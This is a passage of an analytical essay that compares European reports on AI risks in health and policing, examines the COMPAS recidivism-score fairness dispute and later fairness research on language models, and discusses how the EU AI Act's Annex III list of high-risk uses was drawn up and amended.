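Both reports therefore found bias, and both include a point about it that is peculiar to medicine, where software may need data on traits such as ethnicity to work well. Many of FRA's interviewees thought that leaving gender or ethnicity out of the data was enough to prevent discrimination. But the interviewee who worked on the breast cancer program called age, gender and ethnicity relevant, because some groups are more likely to develop certain cancers. CDEI likewise wrote that including data on ethnicity may be very important for good results.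 It described a West Midlands trial of scan-reading software that had been trained mainly on data from Hungarian patients, who may not resemble British ones. This agreement is the best evidence in the two reports that a domain can shape a finding, because FRA's mandate can hardly explain it. A rights agency has good reason to distrust software that sorts people by ethnicity.

Both teams also worried about the quality of health data. FRA cited studies in which patients checked their own files and found that up to half of the information was incomplete or wrong. CDEI's panel put poor data infrastructure among the ten most urgent risks.

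The two reports treated privacy differently. It was central to FRA's interviews, and every interviewee knew about data protection. CDEI's health panel rated the impact of many privacy risks lower than panels in other sectors did, which CDEI attributed to the benefits patients can get from the use of their data. The main exception was the collection of new kinds of health data without meaningful consent, for instance by apps and wearable devices. Privacy may therefore matter less to health experts than to experts in other sectors. FRA could not have found this, because it did not ask interviewees to rank rights against one another.

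The largest difference concerns harm from using too little AI. Four of the 30 statements in CDEI's health survey were explicitly about underuse, and the Centre reported that such risks scored higher in health than in other sectors, perhaps because people may die when a useful tool goes unused. The closest parallel in FRA's interviews is a complaint that data protection law might hinder research. The two bodies' mandates explain most of this difference. FRA asks whether a use of AI interferes with somebody's rights, which leaves no obvious place for the harm of not using it. Its framework did not strictly exclude the subject, though, since the agency also wrote that AI could strengthen people's right to preventive healthcare. FRA could have asked who would lose that benefit if AI went unused, but this was not among its main questions.

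Medical misinformation is missing from FRA's health cases for a more practical reason. The agency defined a use case as a specific application of a technology by a specified actor for a certain goal, and interviewed people who used or developed such applications. Someone who works on a hospital's scanning software is unlikely to bring up what patients read at home. CDEI took a broader view of health that included symptom checkers, search results and social media. Two assessors can therefore both choose "health" and examine largely different things.

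The same risk can rank very differently in the two reports. The German Ethics Council's main worries in medicine were that doctors would lose skills and trust machines too readily, but CDEI's panel placed both among the less likely, lower-impact health risks. This may be partly because the panel looked only three years ahead, and skills can take longer than that to fade. The Council asked what delegation does to people in general, and a slow loss of skills matters a great deal to that question.

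### Policing and criminal justice

FRA described two policing tools in detail. One produces a map of small squares, shaded by the risk of burglary over the next six months, to help the authorities decide where to send officers. The other helps police assess domestic violence cases. An officer fills in two questionnaires, and the software rates the risk of further violence on a three-point scale. The officer can raise the rating but not lower it, so the design favours protecting a victim over sparing a suspect. An interviewee said there was no procedure for questioning the system.

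The agency's main concern was discrimination, and much of its argument rests on crimes missing from police records. In its survey of 42,000 women, only one in five of those who had experienced violence had reported the most serious incident to the police. In another survey, of 25,500 people, victims had reported only three in ten racist hate crimes to the police or any other organisation. People report burglaries more often, perhaps because insurers require it. Software that learns from police records will therefore have fairly good data on burglary and poor data on hate crime.

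FRA's interviewees disagreed about the risk of discrimination. Several people in law enforcement saw none, because their systems did not use data on characteristics such as ethnicity. One person who discussed the burglary map saw a strong risk, because the data are never fully neutral or complete. The agency's warning therefore came at least as much from earlier research as from the interviews.

CDEI reached much the same conclusion. It pointed out that some crime maps are trained only on arrests, so they repeat patterns in whom the police detained, whether or not a court convicted anyone. It also warned that postcodes and income can stand in for ethnicity. Police records reflect what the police did as well as what criminals did, so almost any careful assessor would run into this problem. But the agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement about ethnicity in medicine, because both teams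 relied heavily on published research for policing. CDEI noted that much of the research on bias in criminal justice comes from the United States and doesn't necessarily apply to Britain.

The two reports differ most on facial recognition. CDEI's criminal justice panel rated ten of its 26 risks as both likely and high in impact, and half of these were about the use of facial recognition by police:

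- loss of privacy in public places
- excessive storage of people's data
- bias against groups such as women and ethnic minorities
- inaccurate matches
- use without the public's awareness and agreement

The survey contained no other statements about facial recognition. Biased predictive policing could entrench the over-policing of some communities, and the panel considered it high in impact but less likely. The Centre reported that many British police forces that had tried predictive tools had ended the experiments or started to develop their own tools.

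FRA's 2020 report mentioned facial recognition but did not make it one of the detailed cases. The agency had published a separate paper on police use of the technology in 2019, so this doesn't mean it thought the matter unimportant. But a reader who took the 2020 report as a survey of AI in policing would be misled about which uses are the most worrying. The choice of application within a domain can therefore matter as much as the choice of domain.

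The wording of the survey also affected how prominent facial recognition was. CDEI divided the technology's dangers into five statements but gave over-policing through predictive tools only one. If it had combined the five, facial recognition might have filled only one place in the most urgent group, and the group would have looked more varied even though the technology was just as dangerous.

The reports also differed because the law changed between them. In June 2020, CDEI reported that the High Court had found the legal framework for South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition sufficient. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in August, ruling that individual officers had too much discretion and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or gender. FRA was able to include the ruling in its December report.

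Case selection most clearly affects the coverage of crime victims. CDEI devoted a theme of its criminal justice chapter to the growing amount of data that police request from victims' phones, especially after sexual offences. If a victim refuses, the case may go no further. CDEI cited an inspectorate's findings that requests were disproportionate in 39 per cent of cases and that the forensic examination of phones could take 11 months. These requests raise questions of privacy and access to justice, which are both central to FRA's mandate, but FRA did not include them among its cases because it had chosen predictive policing as its policing application.

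### The same risk in different sectors

The *AI Barometer* also lets readers compare sectors assessed by the same method. The table shows where CDEI's two panels placed nine risks that appear in both surveys.

| Risk | Criminal justice | Health and social care |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in algorithmic decisions | Likely, high impact | Likely, high impact |
| Decisions that nobody can explain | Likely, high impact | Likely, lower impact |
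| People unaware that an algorithm played a part | Likely, high impact | Likely, lower impact |
| More damaging cyberattacks | Less likely, high impact | Likely, high impact |
| Loss of trust in institutions | Less likely, high impact | Likely, high impact |
| Unclear legal responsibility | Less likely, high impact | Likely, lower impact |
| Excessive trust in algorithms | Less likely, high impact | Less likely, lower impact |
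| Loss of professional skills | Less likely, high impact | Less likely, lower impact |
| Public bodies undervaluing their data | Likely, lower impact | Likely, lower impact |

Seven of the nine risks rank differently in health and policing. The inability to explain decisions may rank lower in health because a patient may care more about whether the diagnosis is right, while someone who faces prison needs reasons to contest a decision. Trust may be a more pressing concern in health because people who distrust a hospital can stay away, while defendants cannot avoid court.

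These positions are relative, however, because each panel compared only the risks within its own sector. Even if every risk in a sector were trivial, one of them would still come first. CDEI wrote that its panels perceived the undervaluation of public data as a far greater hazard in healthcare than in any other sector. The survey can show only that it ranked higher among the risks of healthcare than among those of other sectors, and in both surveys in the table it falls into the same broad group.

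The lists also differed. CDEI named regulators' limited resources as one of the most prominent risks across its sectors, but the criminal justice survey contained no statement about them.

Besides the common risks, CDEI highlighted a few for each sector. Bias was among them in criminal justice, finance and health, where organisations make decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan or how to treat an illness. For digital and social media, CDEI highlighted political manipulation, the market power of platforms and addictive design. For energy and utilities, it highlighted the loss of public benefits through underuse, the resources of regulators, and the exclusion of some households and businesses. An assessor who had examined only social media and energy might therefore have said much less about bias, even though CDEI found that it featured highly in almost all sectors.

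CDEI named five factors that typically made a common risk more or less severe: how advanced the use of AI was, how much personal data it involved, how directly it affected people, how public and private bodies interacted, and what regulation already existed. Four of these closely match the criteria CDEI had used to choose its sectors. Five sectors are too few to separate the effects of five factors, and CDEI may have noticed these factors partly because it had started with them in mind.

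FRA generalised further, concluding that AI affects a wide range of fundamental rights "regardless of the field of application". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers so much, from human dignity to consumer protection, that this would be true of almost any use of AI that affects people. The conclusion follows largely from the Charter's breadth, and the four areas illustrate it. The interviews were more important for another finding, that organisations check their systems for technical faults and compliance with data protection law but rarely for effects on other rights.

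People who use AI are reliable sources on what their organisations check, but less reliable on the harm they cause. None of the interviewees in targeted advertising thought that their use of AI harmed fundamental rights. No interviewee or expert directly mentioned the rights of the child, and nobody raised the inclusion of people with disabilities. FRA conceded that the cases it investigated might partly explain the silence about children. Interviewees would probably have said more about children if the study had included schools.

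CDEI's panels had a different weakness, because they ranked risks that the Centre had taken from existing literature. The survey could therefore easily reproduce what people in each sector were already discussing. The workshops partly corrected this. The Centre highlighted the underuse of AI in social care, which it considered less prominent in public debate, although the health panel had ranked it among the lower-impact risks. The Centre's added judgement made the report less predictable, but it also means that the survey alone did not determine which risks the report emphasised.

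Both reports also predate the widespread use of general-purpose chatbots. FRA's interviewees described a chatbot that answered an insurer's customers, and a public body that was considering one for job-seekers. CDEI's criminal justice survey included the risk that chatbots would give people poor legal advice, and the panel rated it less likely and lower in impact. The panel was looking three years ahead, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, but its members could judge the risk only by the chatbots they knew.

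## The COMPAS score and research on algorithmic fairness

Since 2016, the American research on bias in criminal justice that CDEI mentioned has centred on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Computer scientists have used data about its scores to test general ideas of what makes an algorithm fair. The case shows that one domain can influence a whole research field as well as a single report.

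Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS. Authorities in Florida, New York, Wisconsin and California have used it, according to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023). Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software gives them a score from 1 to 10 for each of several risks. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A widely read article described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these record a person's needs and are not used in the prediction.

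### ProPublica's error rates and the developer's reply

The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica chose COMPAS because it was one of the most popular scores in the country, and Broward County because it was a large jurisdiction that used the score before trial and Florida has strong open-records laws. The standard example in algorithmic fairness research therefore came from Broward County partly because reporters could get the data there.

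The reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to public criminal records by name and date of birth. To calculate error rates, they used the 7,214 people they could follow for two years. They counted a new arrest within that time as reoffending, and treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

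| ProPublica's two-year results | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those *not* arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating, while white defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low one. After adjusting for criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending, it still found Black defendants 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

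*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's two-year dataset. The error inflates the share of people arrested again, but it should matter less for the 45 and 23 per cent figures, which cover only people with no new arrest.

Most readers learned of the case from ProPublica's news story *Machine Bias*. It compared two defendants, Borden and Prater. The software had rated Borden the greater risk, but Borden faced no new charges, while Prater later stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. Schauer's warning about vivid cases applies to this pair, but ProPublica also supported its story with figures for thousands of other people.

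In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Its argument relies on the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. This property, called predictive parity, is desirable because if the same rating meant a 60 per cent risk for one group and a 40 per cent risk for another, a judge would have an incentive to take race into account when reading it.

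### How both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the developer's result and ProPublica's were connected. Her formula uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.
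- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk.

The formula is:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate follows from the base rate, the positive predictive value and the false negative rate. In a group of 1,200 people with a base rate of 0.5, 600 reoffend. If the false negative rate is 0.35, the score rates 65 per cent of them, or 390, as higher risk. With a positive predictive value of 0.6, these 390 must make up 60 per cent of everyone rated higher risk, so 650 people have that rating and 260 of them do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 260 out of 600 non-reoffenders, or 43 per cent.

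In a second hypothetical group of 1,200 people, the base rate is 0.4, and PPV and FNR are unchanged. The score rates 520 people as higher risk, including 312 of the 480 reoffenders and 208 of the 720 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 29 per cent. The gap of 14 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates comes entirely from their different base rates.

With Broward County's base rates, equal PPV and equal FNR would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, because the false negative rates differed too. Some imbalance was therefore unavoidable for a score with predictive parity, but the formula doesn't account for all of it.

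Chouldechova also considered how to remove the imbalance. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would make the score much less accurate, because it would miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders, up from 28 per cent. If PPV can differ even slightly between the groups, for example through different cut-offs for "higher risk", many more combinations of error rates become possible. She thought this might be the better approach in some cases.

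Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They asked for three things:

- Among people with a score of, say, 30 per cent, about 30 per cent in each group should reoffend.
- Non-reoffenders in both groups should have the same average score.
- Reoffenders in both groups should have the same average score.

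All three fairness conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

Neither proof settles which condition to give up. Someone who thinks detaining a harmless person is the worst mistake will care most about false positives, while someone who wants judges to read a given score the same way for every group will insist on predictive parity. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

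### What the dispute made prominent

The argument about COMPAS made fairness look like a choice between metrics. Both sides took the score for granted, divided defendants into higher-risk and low-risk groups, and compared Black and white defendants.

The domain also influenced which metrics people discussed. Chouldechova set aside statistical parity, which requires equal shares of each group to get a given result. She thought it suited hiring and university admissions, where the law may require it, but was hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. If the famous case had been about hiring, statistical parity would probably have been central to the dispute.

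ProPublica's data also showed a disparity between men and women, which got much less attention. Among defendants rated high risk, 61 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women reoffended within two years. By Northpointe's standard of equal predictive value, COMPAS was therefore less fair between the sexes than between Black and white defendants. The company offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

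Chouldechova's analysis included only Black and white defendants, who made up 85 per cent of the data. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) describes a gap in interest in Hispanic defendants and focuses on them. The wider field has similar gaps. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 36 tabular datasets across 142 publications. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health, but no publication used that information to test for unfairness.

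### What it made hard to see

People who compare error rates rarely ask whether a court should predict reoffending at all. *It's COMPASlicated*, a critique by Bao, Zhou and colleagues from computer science, psychology and other fields, points out that US law accepts few reasons for detention before trial, mainly the risk of flight and of violent crime. A score that predicts any new arrest within two years measures something broader, and the case may close before the two years are over.

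COMPAS also scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. ProPublica obtained that score but did not analyse it, although it most clearly raises the question of alternatives to prediction. Bao and colleagues note that many people miss court because of work, transport or childcare, and that text reminders or free childcare would help them more than a better prediction. A researcher who starts from the reoffending data has little reason to think of such remedies.

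The data also count arrests rather than crimes. FRA and CDEI made the same point about crime maps, but here the problem affects the measurement of fairness itself. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. Some people whom the data show as wrongly rated higher risk may have reoffended without getting caught. If the police also catch offenders from one group more often, both the error rates and the base rates in the formula are misleading about race, so an algorithm with equal error rates on these data may still be unfair.

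Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. She said she could learn little from a Black man's three past arrests except that he had been living in the city, because the police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things, whereas three arrests suggested to her that a white man was really dangerous.

Finally, judges and local authorities decide what happens after a defendant is scored. In Kentucky, some low-risk defendants go free automatically, while judges elsewhere can ignore the recommendation. One study of several instruments found that the "high-risk" label could mean a predicted chance of rearrest from 10 to 42 per cent. A perfectly balanced score could still lead to unequal detention if judges followed it for white defendants and overrode it for Black ones.

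Specialists knew all of this, and Chouldechova discussed the arrest problem in the same paper as her proof. The problem became easy to overlook once researchers with little interest in courts began using the data.

### How far the dataset spread

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, counted the datasets used in 558 fairness papers published between 2014 and June 2021 at seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops. The papers used 226 datasets, more than 100 of them only once. COMPAS appeared in 81 papers, or about 15 per cent. It ranked second, after Adult with 118 papers and ahead of German Credit with 35.

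The share is higher in research on correcting biased algorithms. Of 324 papers with experiments covered in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 51 per cent used COMPAS and 77 per cent used Adult. In *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers methods for training one model on data that stay in separate places, 25 per cent of 48 papers used COMPAS. COMPAS was therefore a standard test in one large branch of the field, while the field as a whole drew on many other domains, including medicine, education and search engines.

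The popularity of the Adult dataset complicates the claim that COMPAS set the field's questions. Adult comes from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, which Fabris and colleagues consider of little social use. Like the COMPAS data, it is a table of people with a yes-or-no outcome and columns for race and sex. Researchers were running fairness experiments in this format years before ProPublica's investigation, so COMPAS cannot have introduced it. COMPAS is much more closely linked to research on the trade-offs between fairness metrics, since Chouldechova set out to explain the dispute over COMPAS, and Kleinberg and his co-authors used it as their first example.

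Unlike the Adult dataset, COMPAS involves a real and important decision. Bao and colleagues explain why researchers kept using it. A conference may give authors less than a week to add an experiment a reviewer requests, so they use a free dataset that contains people and demographic labels. Leaving out a standard dataset can also get a paper rejected, which pushes even sceptical authors to include it.

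According to Bao and colleagues, some papers treated a high-risk rating as the outcome a defendant would want, merely because the dataset codes it as the "positive" label. They advised researchers to stop using COMPAS as a generic example and suggested well-designed simulations instead. This advice can be hard to follow. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the objections but uses COMPAS anyway, to compare its method with an earlier one tested on the same data.

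### A general result from a narrow case

Chouldechova's formula is a good reply to the charge that a field built on data from one Florida county must be parochial, because it is arithmetic and holds for any yes-or-no prediction about groups with different base rates. Geddes's warning is about conclusions that researchers draw from observed cases, so it does not apply to the formula. If a disease is more common among men than women, a test with equal PPV and equal FNR for both sexes must give a larger share of healthy men a false alarm. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss medical diagnosis and online advertising as well as the courts, and their theorem applies to human decision-makers as much as to software.

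A single case can lead to a general conclusion if that conclusion is proved mathematically. The question arose in Broward County, but a medical dispute could have led to the same mathematics, and the proof does not need to be confirmed with data from a second county.

But the theorem applies where someone predicts a definite outcome for members of known groups. It cannot establish how many uses of AI fit that description, or how important such trade-offs are among the problems of AI. How much an error matters morally also depends on the domain. A false positive may keep a defendant in jail before trial. US federal courts, however, use another risk score to decide which people under supervision need more help, and a false positive there may benefit the person.

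### Fairness research on language models

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often don't fit the pattern. Someone who asks for help with an email gets text rather than a yes or no, and usually nothing happens later that would show whether the answer was correct. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model meets the usual group fairness metrics, because there are too many combinations of populations, uses and sensitive traits.

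They also describe a possible unfairness that a table of false positives would not show, because it involves no decision about anybody. A person who asks an LLM how coffee beans are roasted may get an answer drawn from websites and never visit them, so the people who wrote the pages get nothing in return.

Some researchers have nevertheless tested LLMs on the old task of predicting who will reoffend. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) has an LLM make this prediction from the records of Broward County defendants, including race, sex and the COMPAS score itself. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares LLMs with older prediction methods on six tasks, one of them based on COMPAS and race. The older methods were significantly less biased in 13 of 18 comparisons. This is a useful warning to anyone planning to replace a scoring system with a chatbot, but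 it concerns only a small part of what people do with LLMs.

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) kept the prediction format but changed the domain to housing placement. The researchers worked with a non-profit organisation on real placements and added summaries of outreach workers' notes to the data. After further training on the task, a model was more accurate and the disparities between groups were smaller. Working with a partner who knows the domain is close to what Bao and colleagues had recommended.

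Other work has moved further from COMPAS. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) presents a method that breaks long answers into separate claims and checks whether answers for different groups differ more than answers within one group. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that equal treatment is always fair. The US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that treats the sexes alike on this question is wrong. The researchers tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods for reducing bias could make this kind of error worse. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Asking them to identify relevant differences before deciding improved the results.

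Old metrics can also give uninformative results in new settings. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), most models correctly answered "unknown" when a question gave too little information. This made favourable answers about any group so rare that one fairness metric stayed close to zero and another often had no finite value. A near-zero disparity in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

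Research on LLMs has therefore partly moved away from the COMPAS template, though comparing groups remains its main method. The choice of task still affects the results. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) notes that audits of how LLMs allocate jobs and other resources have produced contradictory results, even for the same models, and that differences in the tasks they used may explain this. Earlier audits also left out common tasks such as ranking candidates and dividing a sum of money.

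*HALF* (2025) directly tests whether LLMs' bias varies by domain, using tasks from areas where organisations deploy them, such as healthcare, law, hiring and education. Models with low bias in one domain often had severe bias in another. A theorem inspired by the COMPAS score applies to hospitals without further testing, but a model's good result on a courtroom task is poor evidence of whether it will treat patients fairly.

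## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk areas

In the European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, the choice of case domains has legal consequences. Annex III names eight areas and, within each, the uses of AI that lawmakers considered especially dangerous to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies that sell software for a use missing from the annex usually escape the Act's strictest requirements, whereas an ethics council that leaves out a field tells its readers less about it.

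### The eight areas and what follows from them

The table condenses the list from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. Public benefits and policing were also among FRA's cases in its 2020 report.

| Area | Main uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating or electricity supply |
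| Education and training | Admissions, marking, setting a person's level of education, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks by behaviour or traits, monitoring staff |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits and healthcare, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls and triage |
| Law enforcement | Lie detectors, reliability of evidence, profiling, the risk that someone will commit or suffer a crime |
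| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detectors, risk assessment of travellers, visa and asylum applications, identifying people |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges to research and apply the law, influencing elections and votes |

The list covers particular uses, not whole sectors, so a program that draws up a school's timetable is not on it. Systems on the list count as high-risk. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use training data of adequate quality, and write technical documentation before selling it. The provider must also make human oversight possible.

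These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, citing late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

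A system outside Annex III can still fall under other parts of the Act. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, which is why Annex III has no separate area for medicine. The Act also bans some practices and requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Everything else belongs to a category that the Commission calls "minimal to no risk". The name is a generalisation, since most systems are in the category only because nobody put them on a list. Annex III has no entry for software that decides which debtors a collection agency should pursue, but that does not show that the software's risks are minimal.

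### The exception in Article 6(3)

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have made every system with a listed use high-risk. During the negotiations, lawmakers added an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
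- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

A program that converts job applications to a common format could qualify for the exception, but one that ranks the applicants could not. *High risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, points out that the exception never applies to systems that profile individuals.

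The provider decides whether its own product qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The original Act also required a short public summary of the grounds in that database, but the European Union dropped this requirement in the Digital Omnibus. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but journalists and researchers will see only which condition the provider relied on. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell how much of each area the law actually covers.

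### From the white paper to the final text

The Commission first described its approach in a white paper in February 2020. It proposed that an application should generally count as high-risk only if significant risks were likely both in its sector, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and in its particular use. Faults in a hospital's appointment system, for example, would not normally be serious enough to meet the second condition. The Commission suggested treating recruitment, other uses affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification as high-risk in any sector.

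The Commission's April 2021 proposal dropped the sector condition and listed high-risk uses under eight headings. Employment and biometrics, which had been exceptions to that condition, became headings of their own. The list also added education and credit scoring, while most of healthcare and transport moved to the rules on products.

The eight headings stayed almost the same over the next three years of negotiation, but the uses listed under them changed. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares the proposal with the positions of the Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament. In December 2022 the Council deleted three uses: police detection of deepfakes, analysis of large crime datasets, and checks of travel documents. It added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. Parliament wanted to add exam monitoring, systems for influencing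 elections, and the software that recommends posts on the largest social media platforms. The final text includes exams and elections but not social media. Predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality moved from the high-risk list to the list of banned uses.

The Commission's impact assessment cited research and known incidents for the uses it proposed. The Act's preamble mostly explains why harm could be serious. An admissions system can determine the course of someone's life, for example, and an insurance system can exclude people financially. These are good reasons for regulating a use, but they don't show that the listed uses cause more harm than others. The drafters were partly selecting on the outcome, harm, which is easier to defend in a law than in a study because a law is meant to prevent harm rather than measure it.

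Evidence of harm explains the Council's deletions less well. All three concerned police or border authorities, which are run by the governments that made the deletions. Those governments may have had good practical reasons, such as not wanting to slow down passport checks. Still, they had a say in which of their own activities the rules would cover. Geddes's researchers and the German Ethics Council never had to deal with this conflict of interest.

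### Adding to the list

Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To assess the risk, the Commission has to consider eleven criteria. The table gives rough judgements on eight of them for a listed use, software that flags housing benefit recipients as possible fraudsters, and an unlisted one, companion chatbots.

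| Criterion | Flagging benefit fraud | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | Needless investigations and violations of rights | Repeated concerns, but the Commission wants more evidence |
| Data | Income, housing, family | Intimate conversations |
| Human control | An official can check the flag | Usually nobody checks a reply |
| Dependence on the result | Claimants can't opt out | Users can leave, unless attachment makes it hard |
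| Vulnerability | High | High for users who are lonely, ill or very young |
| Reversibility | Authorities can repay money, but not undo all the consequences | Harm to mental health may last |
| Possible benefit | Less fraud | Company and support |
| Protection from other laws | Data protection | Data protection, consumer and platform law, sometimes medical device law |

The fraud software does worse on evidence of harm and on dependence, and the chatbot does worse on human control. The chatbot's kind of harm affects health or safety, and the Act does not count such effects as easily reversible (Securiti, *Article 7*). An assessor could reasonably conclude that some companion chatbots are as risky as the fraud software.

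That conclusion would not be enough to put them on the list, because companionship is not one of the eight areas. A chatbot that recognises emotions from a user's voice is already high-risk under biometrics, but a similar one that reads only text is not, even if its users are just as attached to it. Article 112 of the Act requires the European Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on whether the law needs new areas, and adding one would take new legislation.

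The second condition also makes additions to the list depend on earlier choices, because the Commission must compare each candidate with uses that lawmakers chose between 2021 and 2024. Schauer's judges similarly compare later disputes with the first one they considered. Several of the criteria, such as dependence on a result and unequal power, fit best where an institution decides about an individual, as in the German Ethics Council's four fields.

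The power to add uses may not even be available yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the article applies only from 2 December 2027.

### The first review

The European Commission must still consider every year whether the list needs changing. It published its first review, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, in May 2026 and left Annex III as it was. Many national governments had told it that a change would be premature. About 20 per cent of the 547 respondents to a public consultation suggested new uses or areas. The Commission counted people who had skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the level of support for it is unclear.

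The review also examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, gathered mostly from media reports between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 10 per cent concerned regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission selected about 30 per cent for closer study, and only a third of these, or roughly one in ten of all the incidents, were likely to belong to the eight areas in Annex III.

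These figures don't establish that the list misses nine-tenths of the harm, because newspapers are more likely to report a fake video of a politician than a wrongly refused benefit, which the claimant may never trace to an algorithm. The incidents also came from all over the world, and many descriptions were too short to classify reliably. Still, the figures show that a reader who looked only at Annex III would encounter little of the public record of AI harm.

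The closer study also found gaps within the areas. A significant number of incidents involved political disinformation, mostly deepfakes, which fell under democratic processes but did not clearly match a listed use. Respondents also pointed to tenant screening and to insurance other than life and health. The Commission decided to monitor most of these problems and to clarify some in guidelines, which it published in draft the same month.

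One government had suggested adding systems that help authorities decide on driving or firearms licences to the high-risk list. The Commission found "scant evidence" that this was justified. Two months later, in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Union used tools for assessing permit and licence applications as an example of harmful bias. It was explaining why providers of systems outside the high-risk list may need sensitive data to detect bias. The two positions are compatible because adding a system to the list depends on the comparison that Article 7 requires, and a system can be biased without being as dangerous as those already listed.

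The Omnibus did not change the wording of Annex III, but it may have narrowed one area. The critical infrastructure area covers only "safety components". Under the new definition, components used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Several respondents to the consultation had asked for a broader definition that would include systems needed to keep infrastructure running.

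### Models with no fixed use

According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider specifies. This works for software that marks exams but works badly for a general-purpose model, which can mark exams, rank job applicants and write poems without having been built for any of these tasks.

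If an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, it can become the provider of a high-risk system under the final Act, with duties concerning a model whose training data it has never seen. The company that sells the chatbot must normally provide the employer with information and technical access. But the company has no such duty if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, and the employer may then be unable to meet its obligations.

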